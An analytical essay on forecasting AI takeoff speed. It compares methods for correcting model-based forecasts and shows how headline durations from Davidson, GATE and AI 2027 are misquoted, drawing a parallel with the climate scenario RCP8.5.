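### Do errors about capability and impact lean in different directions?

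Recent forecasts of AI's capabilities have erred in both directions. Forecasters expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and mostly expected slower progress in 2026 than occurred. These errors are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the revisions by Davidson and by Lifland and colleagues both rely heavily on the same METR assessment.

Forecasts of impact more often overestimate the speed of change. Zimmer's forecast for driverless rides and GATE's figures for investment were far too high, and AI hasn't influenced elections in the way many people feared. But the IEA underestimated solar power by just as much, so a technology can also spread much faster than experts expect once it is cheap and easy to install.

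There is also reason to discount the pattern, because fast forecasts can usually be tested sooner than slow ones. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2027 can fail in 2027, when it will probably still be too early to tell whether a forecast of 2060 was wrong. So early in any technology's history, most of the impact forecasts that have already failed will be the fast ones, even if the slow ones turn out to be just as wrong.

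Capability forecasts have less of this problem, because new models arrive every few months and can show that a forecast was too slow as easily as too fast. Their record is therefore more informative, but it doesn't provide a correction that stays reliable. A forecaster who slowed every prediction by a third because of *AI 2027*'s first year would have been even further off in 2026.

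## Methods for correcting a model's output

Forecasters can use at least seven methods, rather than a fixed correction, to turn a model's output into a prediction. Each method requires different information.

To compare these methods, I'll use an invented model whose takeoff durations follow a lognormal distribution. The median is three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 10.8. The spread is close to that of Davidson's 2023 results, but any correction applied to this model is illustrative.

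### Adjusting by judgment

The simplest method is to list what the model omits and adjust its numbers by judgment, as Davidson did in 2023. This can account for things nobody knows how to model, such as a sudden jump in capability. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the practice by arguing that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone.

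It is hard to tell afterwards whether an adjustment improved a forecast. Using the model behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland got a median date of December 2028 for superhuman coding AI, which he moved to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he was glad he had, because the group's newer model gave later dates. He then moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 for similar reasons. Less than a year later, he expected AI to reach a harder milestone, replacing a company's best researchers, in 2027. If that forecast is right, his second adjustment went in the wrong direction, and perhaps his first did too. He had checked the first against another model, not against events.

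Forecasters can at least give the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. Readers who disagree with one adjustment can then remove it and keep the others.

### Putting the friction into the equations

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines in detail a friction that simple models of a software intelligence explosion ignore, the time needed to train new AI models. Many improvements to AI algorithms help only once developers have trained a new model with them, and training a leading model takes about three months.

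Davidson estimates that without retraining, software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, developers have to improve the software and then train the model to produce each new generation of AI, so doubling the pace requires halving the time for both steps. They can halve the training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of to build a smarter model. Progress then becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so it still accelerates, but more slowly.

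This has a modest effect on the total time. If software has to double N times for progress to become twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. The time until software becomes infinitely good (which real limits would prevent) is then the length of the first doubling multiplied by

1 / (1 − 2^(−1/N)).

This is 7.7 when N is five and 9.2 when N is six, so retraining makes the explosion about 19% longer. In a very aggressive scenario, retraining raises N from one to two and makes the explosion 71% longer. Retraining therefore has the largest proportional effect on the fastest takeoffs.

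Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. The model starts when AI has just automated AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
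| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes these explosions two to three and a half times as long. The simpler calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI takes over the research. The spreadsheet instead assumes that automation comes suddenly, when training runs still take months. To choose between a 20% delay and a 200% delay, a forecaster has to know how gradually AI will take over the research.

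Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs first become much shorter or AI improves a lot without retraining. His calculations leave out better prompts, tools and ways of running a model, which take effect without a new training run.

In Davidson and Houlden's later model for Forethought, including retraining made almost no difference. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one rose from 56% to 57%, and the chance of fitting ten years into one rose from 17% to 19%. In their median run, software initially has to double 20 times for progress to become twice as fast, so one more doubling hardly matters. The changes are small enough to be noise, but the equations also give a reason to expect increases. When progress starts to slow, developers can let training runs get longer again, which makes the slowdown gentler. Simply adding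 20% to every duration would not capture this effect.

Adding a friction to the equations requires a mechanism and a number, and the number is often a guess. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model so that AI is slower to learn which experimental results will matter in practice. This skill improves by 0.5 standard deviations, instead of 3, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The change delays the modeled arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The skill is plausibly hard to train because nobody can score it quickly, which supports a number below 3 but doesn't justify choosing 0.5 rather than 2.

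### Adding a separate distribution of delays

Some delays, such as a year-long pause agreed by governments, don't fit into a model's equations. A forecaster can instead estimate how likely each length of delay is and add the delays to the durations the model predicts.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a three-year interruption and a 60% chance of none. The invented model gives a 50% chance that takeoff takes less than three years. An interrupted takeoff takes at least three years, so the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The median rises from 3 years to 4.6. Adding the average delay of 1.2 years to the old median would have given 4.2 years, and adding the median delay, which is zero, would have left it at 3.

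This calculation assumes that interruptions are equally likely in fast and slow takeoffs. If they all happen in the faster half of takeoffs, 80% of that half is interrupted, and the chance of a takeoff under three years is only 10%. If they all happen in the slower half, that chance stays at 50%. So the forecaster needs to estimate how likely an interruption is at each speed of takeoff, which is much harder than estimating how likely it is overall.

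The method suits one-off delays that fall between the two milestones, but not frictions such as retraining, whose effect changes as progress speeds up, or delays that overlap with something the model already includes.

### Weighting scenarios

A conditional forecast becomes a prediction once someone adds the probability of the condition and a forecast for what happens if it fails. The invented model's 50% applies if there are few frictions. Suppose that case has a probability of 40%, and that otherwise the chance of a takeoff under three years is 15%. The overall chance is

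0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.29, or 29%.

The model supplies only one of these three numbers, the 50%. If the probability of few frictions were 20% or 60% instead of 40%, the answer would be 22% or 36%. If the figure for a world with many frictions were 5% or 30% instead of 15%, the answer would be 23% or 38%. That figure matters just as much as the model's 50%, but people tend to argue about the 50%, and usually nobody has modelled the world with many frictions.

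The 50% may also be wrong for this purpose, even if the model is right about a world where something keeps frictions out. If fast takeoffs provoke regulation, the takeoffs that happen to escape regulation will mostly be slow. Replacing 50% with 30% for this reason lowers the overall chance of a fast takeoff to 21%.

The single figure is useful to someone making one bet, but less useful to a government deciding whether to regulate, because the government's decision changes which scenario occurs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends asking how forecasts change under different policies. A government following this advice would look at the 50% and the 15% separately.

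### Choosing a reference class

Reference class forecasting corrects a forecast by the average error of similar past forecasts. It works well for building projects, where thousands of completed cases have a plan and an outcome. There are no completed AI takeoffs to compare with, so a forecaster has to decide which past forecasts count as similar.

The choice of historical comparison can even determine the direction of the correction. Electrification suggests that AI's effects will take decades, but Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and they warn against assuming that past delays will recur.

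Past forecasts of AI give no clearer answer. One analysis of a small dataset found that people tend to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked, which suggests that such forecasts are usually too early. But between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This suggests that recent forecasts have been too late.

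*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that forecasts based on computing power have a surprisingly good record. Its examples include Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s, and Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Moravec's first prediction was wrong, so the record depends on which of his forecasts one counts.

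Two possible reference classes give very different corrections to the invented model's three-year forecast. If progress runs at 65% of the forecast pace, as it did in the first year of *AI 2027*, three years becomes 4.6 years. If the model is instead like Davidson's, effective compute may grow 10.7-fold a year when the modeller expected 3.6-fold. That growth is 1.85 times as fast in orders of magnitude, and if takeoff speeds up by the same factor, three years becomes 1.6 years. Each class contains only one forecast, so neither gives a reliable average.

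### Averaging models from different camps

Averaging models' predictions helps when the models make different mistakes that partly cancel, but only if they predict the same thing. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The average of their dates, about 2037, isn't a forecast of either event.

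Models that use the same method also share its mistakes. Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the compute needed for human-level AI using the approach in *Biological Anchors*, so an average of the two gives that approach a lot of weight. Several of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues compared in November 2026 rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

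If the models do predict the same thing, averaging their probabilities is better than averaging their medians. Suppose a sceptical model has a median of 15 years and the same proportional spread as the invented one, so that it gives a 5% chance of a takeoff in under three years. Weighting the two models equally raises that chance to 28% and gives a median of 6.7 years, while averaging their medians would give nine years. Using equal weights means judging each camp equally likely to be right. Averaging also hides a disagreement that may not go away. In a forecasting tournament that Sarma and colleagues describe, skilled forecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion.

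### Re-estimating from measurements

The last method is to measure something the model predicts along the way and use it to correct the model. For example, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR's assessment of Anthropic implied. The measured speed-up already reflects every friction and accelerant at the company, so nobody has to list them.

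But very few runs matched, so the corrected forecast comes from runs the forecasters had thought unlikely. A run may also match the speed-up for the wrong reason. In the median matching run, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a median researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. If real AI wasn't that good by then, such runs may be poor guides to 2027.

It is also easy to enter a measurement as the wrong parameter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why making overall progress twice as fast requires speeding up researchers by much more than that:

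1. Overall progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power doesn't speed up, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
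3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the increase may have to be about ten times.

Someone who entered "2" as the speed-up in researchers' work would therefore understate it about fivefold. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12, close to her estimate. Their reports give her estimate some support, but an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

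A single measurement often can't show which part of a model was wrong. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort improves AI. Anthropic's faster progress shows that the whole loop is stronger than he thought, but the more someone doubts that AI supplied the extra labour, the more they should conclude that research effort improves AI more than expected. Davidson is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that progress will keep accelerating, partly because computing power may later run short.

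Re-estimation can also involve more judgment than it seems. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. The new estimates relied on measurements, but Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Both changes brought his forecast forward.

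Measurements say little about frictions that haven't started yet. No measurement taken in October 2026 can include a law passed in 2027.

### Double counting and other common errors

Frictions often enter a model through its data. If researchers have always had to wait for training runs, estimates of past progress already include that wait. Davidson and Houlden therefore treat training time as part of the initial speed of progress in their model, and their retraining variant changes only how that speed develops. Adding another three months to every generation would count the same wait twice.

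Algorithms that work much better in larger training runs raise a similar problem, because they lose some of their benefit if hardware stops growing. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 for the returns to software research already includes a cut from 3 to 1.7 for this reason, so subtracting more for it would be double counting. Davidson argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the right correction depends on how companies measure progress. If they compare algorithms every few months, as he thinks likely, their training runs grow little between comparisons, so their figures include little of the gain that depends on larger runs and need only a small correction.

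A milestone's definition can also include a friction. Davidson's definition of "readily automate" already allows up to a year for adjustment, so a reader who adds a delay for ordinary changes in workflow may be counting that delay twice.

Factors that speed up progress can also be counted twice. AI has already contributed to the recent growth in benchmark scores, so a forecaster who extrapolates that growth and then multiplies it by AI's current speed-up overestimates the pace of progress.

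Another common error is to correct only towards slower takeoff. If every correction on a list makes takeoff longer, the list is probably incomplete. Davidson and Houlden chose a median initial speed-up of 8, below most of their own estimates, saying they would "err conservative". In their model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, so using 15 instead would nearly halve its duration. A reader who adds delays to their results without noticing this conservative choice corrects twice in the same direction.

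Readers also apply economy-wide delays to work inside AI companies, but the history of electrification is almost no help in predicting how soon an AI company can use its own model to design the next one.

### Seven methods applied to one headline

The table applies each method to the invented three-year takeoff, using the delays, weights and sceptical model from above. The judgment row lengthens every takeoff by 30% and then replaces a tenth of them with takeoffs of under a year, roughly as Davidson did. The last row assumes that a measured speed-up is three times as likely when takeoff will last less than three years as when it will last longer.

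| Method | Median takeoff, years | Chance of under three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 3.0 | 50% |
| Judgment | 3.4 | 46% |
| Retraining in the equations, adding 20% | 3.6 | 43% |
| Separate distribution of delays | 4.6 | 30% |
| Scenario weighting | 5.6 | 29% |
| Reference class: *AI 2027*'s first year | 4.6 | 33% |
| Reference class: Davidson's growth in effective compute | 1.6 | 73% |
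| Averaging with a sceptical model | 6.7 | 28% |
| Re-estimating from a measured speed-up | 2.0 | 75% |

The median for scenario weighting also assumes that takeoffs with many frictions have the same proportional spread as the others.

The methods give different answers mostly because their inputs differ. A sceptical enough reader could arrive at ten years by judgment, and a disappointing measurement would have made the takeoff in the last row slower instead of faster. Applying all the methods in turn would be a mistake, because they could count the same friction more than once. New regulation, for example, could be part of a judgmental adjustment, a distribution of delays and a scenario with many frictions.

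Re-estimation seems the best method for forecasting AI progress inside companies over the next year or two, because that progress can be measured and new data arrives every few months. Longer-range forecasts also need equations for frictions that grow as progress speeds up, such as retraining. A separate distribution of delays is better for a pause or a chip shortage with a fairly clear beginning and end.

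Forecasts of economic impact have to rely more on reference classes, because there is less to measure. Using several classes and reporting the range is safer than choosing one. Averaging the two camps' forecasts makes sense for a reader who has no good reason to prefer either and has checked that both are forecasting the same milestones. Judgment is most useful for what the other methods can't cover, including the possibility that the model is wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

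## How headline takeoff durations are stated, cited and misread

Correcting a takeoff forecast helps only if the reader starts with the forecast its author made. Many people first see these numbers in a summary, a table or a news headline, where the milestones or conditions may differ from those in the original forecast, sometimes because the forecasters themselves changed them.

### Davidson's three years

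Davidson's three-year figure measures the time from when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. In the forum post that introduced his report, he defined "readily" in a note, repeated the definition in several other notes, and distinguished capability from deployment in the main text. He gave about a 40% chance that takeoff would last more than five years.

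Scott Alexander began his summary of the report, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by saying that Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do "20% of all human jobs" and AI that can do 100%. But Davidson counted tasks rather than jobs, and only cognitive tasks, which excludes most of a plumber's work. If AI could readily do a fifth of the tasks in every office job, it could be close to his 20% milestone without being able to do any whole job.

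Alexander later explained that "can automate" means AI is theoretically smart enough, and that even a very smart AI can't do plumbing without a robot body. He thus separated capability from deployment, but left out Davidson's conditions about profit and adjustment time. Near the end, Alexander wrote that takeoff will go "from 20% of the economy to 100% in ~3 years". Anyone who reads only that sentence will expect AI to take over the economy in three years, but Davidson's rough estimate for actual deployment was ten.

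Davidson also used the figure "three years" in a later estimate, where it measures the speed of AI progress rather than the length of takeoff. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he estimated in March 2025 that we would most likely see three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten. A larger number here means a faster takeoff, whereas in the 2023 estimate it means a slower one. A reader who confused the two could find the possibility of ten years reassuring.

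### GATE's 23% and 30%

In its launch announcement for *GATE*, Epoch wrote twice that the model "predicts" a result, then advised readers near the end not to treat its results as precise quantitative predictions. Potlogea and Ho also call the 23% growth figure for 2027 a prediction, although they don't believe it. Modellers use "predict" for whatever a model calculates, but most people take the word to mean that someone expects the result to happen.

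In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin introduced the 23% growth figure as the "headline grabber" among GATE's "bold claims". They mentioned that it came from the default scenario but then judged it as a forecast of actual growth, and later in the conversation the figure became 27%. They also asked separately whether the model was useful for planning, and Benzell began about 90% confident that it would be.

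Epoch announced on social media that GATE predicts 30% annual growth. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists this in a table as 30% "excess" growth, next to 0.07% for Acemoglu. But 30% is the total growth rate. The world economy already grows by about 3% a year, so AI would add about 27 percentage points. Mowshowitz's *On Not Feeling the AGI* contains the same error.

The period the 30% covers is also unclear. Cunningham describes it as growth by 2035, but he also quotes Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, discussing an average over ten years. Average growth of 30% for ten years would make the economy about 14 times as large, while growth that rose steadily from 3% in the first year to 30% in the tenth would make it only about 4.5 times as large. Erdil added that he didn't personally expect 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years, but the table leaves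 this out.

A short qualification can prevent much of the confusion. The economics columnist Tim Harford (2025) wrote in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that Epoch thinks growth could exceed 20% a year "once certain preconditions are met". He doesn't name the preconditions in that sentence, but readers at least know they exist. Mowshowitz was more specific and warned that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions.

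### A singularity within six years

In their abstract, Davidson and colleagues condition their six-year figure on full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. In the next sentence, they claim that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks, so a reader could easily conclude that the six-year simulation includes bottlenecks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the six-year figure comes from an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" that leaves out bottlenecks. The calibration uses an elasticity of substitution of one, so tasks that only people can do never cap output. They add that when feedback is only just strong enough for an explosion, output may take many decades to reach infinity. *World Commerce Review* republished their column with these qualifications intact.

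According to the column, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would also be enough for explosive growth. This figure could just as easily be quoted without its conditions. It ignores bottlenecks too, and reaching 13% doesn't mean that growth explodes soon.

News coverage of another 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, shows how a headline can leave out a condition. Dong Jing's headline for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn says that a year of today's AI progress may in future take only five weeks. According to the article, the pace could rise tenfold in about 18 months if AI automates all AI research and the returns to research stay about as high as they have been. The summary below the headline includes the condition about full automation, so only people who read just the headline would miss it. They might also think that takeoff itself lasts five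 weeks, when the calculation allows about 18 months just to reach that speed.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

When the AI Futures Project began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The title gave the year they considered most likely, which was earlier than either man's median by then.

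The AI Futures Project was also less confident about the later parts of the scenario. It starts its role-playing exercises in April 2027 of the scenario, just after a US company builds a superhuman coder and before the takeoff to superintelligence. It chose that date as the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

When the group published later dates, several newspapers and magazines misreported the change. The business magazine *Inc.* claimed in a headline that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. The headline presented a most likely year as a firm prediction and replaced the original milestone with human extinction. Even in the scenario's worse ending, AI doesn't kill everyone until 2030.

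The AI Futures Project also objects that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the most likely year from its old forecast with a new result based on median parameters. The newspapers also attributed the model's default output, which used Lifland's parameters, to Kokotajlo.

These mistakes can make a revision look much larger than it was. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, or about two and a half years if we treat "2028" as the middle of that year. A reader who starts from the 2027 in the title instead gets three and a half years. A reader who compares 2027 with Lifland's new median, the start of 2035, gets seven and a half years, although Lifland's median moved by only about three and a half.

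### Which way the errors lean

Most of these misreadings belong to five types.

| Misreading | Example | What the reader gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed start or end point | Cognitive tasks become all human jobs | Expects AI to do physical work too soon |
| Capability read as impact | AI goes from 20% of the economy to 100% in three years | Expects economic change too soon |
| Median or most likely year read as certainty | AGI will arrive in 2027 | Ignores earlier and later outcomes |
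| Condition dropped | A year of progress will take five weeks | Usually expects too fast a takeoff |
| Old inputs quoted as current | Davidson's three years, quoted without the date 2023 | Could err either way |

Outdated inputs can make a headline figure too high or too low. Software has improved much faster than Davidson assumed, so his three-year takeoff estimate may be too long, whereas GATE's 23% figure for 2027 depends on investment that never happened.

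Citing a takeoff duration without its conditions, or treating a forecast of AI capabilities as a forecast of their impact, usually makes takeoff look faster. Some of the bias that critics find in takeoff models may come from the way people cite them. Such errors can't explain all of it, since a model can predict too fast a takeoff even when it is cited accurately.

### What climate scientists did about RCP8.5

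Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem. RCP8.5 is a 2011 scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. It assumes a large population, slow technological progress, no new climate policy and about five times as much coal use by 2100. The name refers to 8.5 watts of extra warming per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2100.

The developers of the climate scenario RCP8.5 placed it near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy, and the researchers who assembled it and three other scenarios warned that none was a forecast. Many scientists and journalists still called it "business as usual", partly because Keywan Riahi and colleagues had described it as a relatively conservative business-as-usual case in the paper that introduced it.

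In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the RCP8.5 emissions scenario as the likely outcome. They estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the scenario. That supports using it for the next few decades, but it is weak evidence about 2100, because much of the scenario's growth in coal use comes later. Early data would be similarly weak evidence for a takeoff model, because several models with very different endings could match the first few years.

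The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) noted in 2021 that the likelihood of such high emissions was now considered low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues then designed new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judged the old high-emissions path implausible, lowered the top of the emissions range and included a scenario in which current policies continue.

The 2011 warnings didn't prevent the misreading, so changing the set of scenarios may work better than adding another caveat. Takeoff modellers could publish a run that includes their best guesses about frictions alongside the default run. GATE's optional frictions are off by default, so users first see the result without them. A realistic run would be harder to build for takeoff than for climate, because nobody can measure how today's institutions would respond to AI that doesn't exist yet.

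### Who is responsible?

Authors know that many people will read only a title or an abstract, so they are responsible for what careful readers would conclude from those alone. By that standard, Davidson and colleagues are mostly to blame if readers think the six-year simulation includes bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame for the confusion about its dates, because it hadn't made its old medians prominent. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast in the text is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the title omits this condition. "Looks like" hedges the claim somewhat, but "after all" suggests that they had firmly predicted 2027 before.

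Readers are responsible for noticing conditions stated in the same sentence as the number. Davidson put "readily" and "cognitive tasks" in his main definition, so someone who reports these as "all human jobs" has changed his claim. But he used "readily" in a technical sense, and few people would guess that it includes profitability and a one-year limit. He could have avoided some of the confusion by writing "could profitably automate within a year" whenever he gave the headline figure.

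A commenter on the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested using standard words for different levels of probability. This would help when readers mistake a median for a certainty, but not when someone changes the milestone or leaves out a condition.

### Questions to ask about a takeoff duration

The six questions below would catch most of these errors. The answers are for the claim that AI will cause a singularity within six years.

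1. What starts and stops the clock? It starts when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, not when the paper came out. It stops when output becomes infinite, which can't literally happen.
2. Does the figure describe what AI can do or its effect on the world? It describes an effect, since AI has to be doing the work and raising output.
3. What has to be true? Tasks that only people can do must not hold back the rest, and the economy must reinvest enough of its extra output.
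4. Is it a median, a most likely value or a single run? It is one illustrative calculation, so it gives no probability that an explosion will take less than six years.
5. How old are the inputs? Davidson and colleagues draw on estimates of research returns from papers published in 2020 and 2024, so newer measurements could change the result.
6. Do the authors expect it to happen? They describe their analysis as "a statement about possibility", and expect bottlenecks and limits on building computing power to affect whether and how fast growth explodes.
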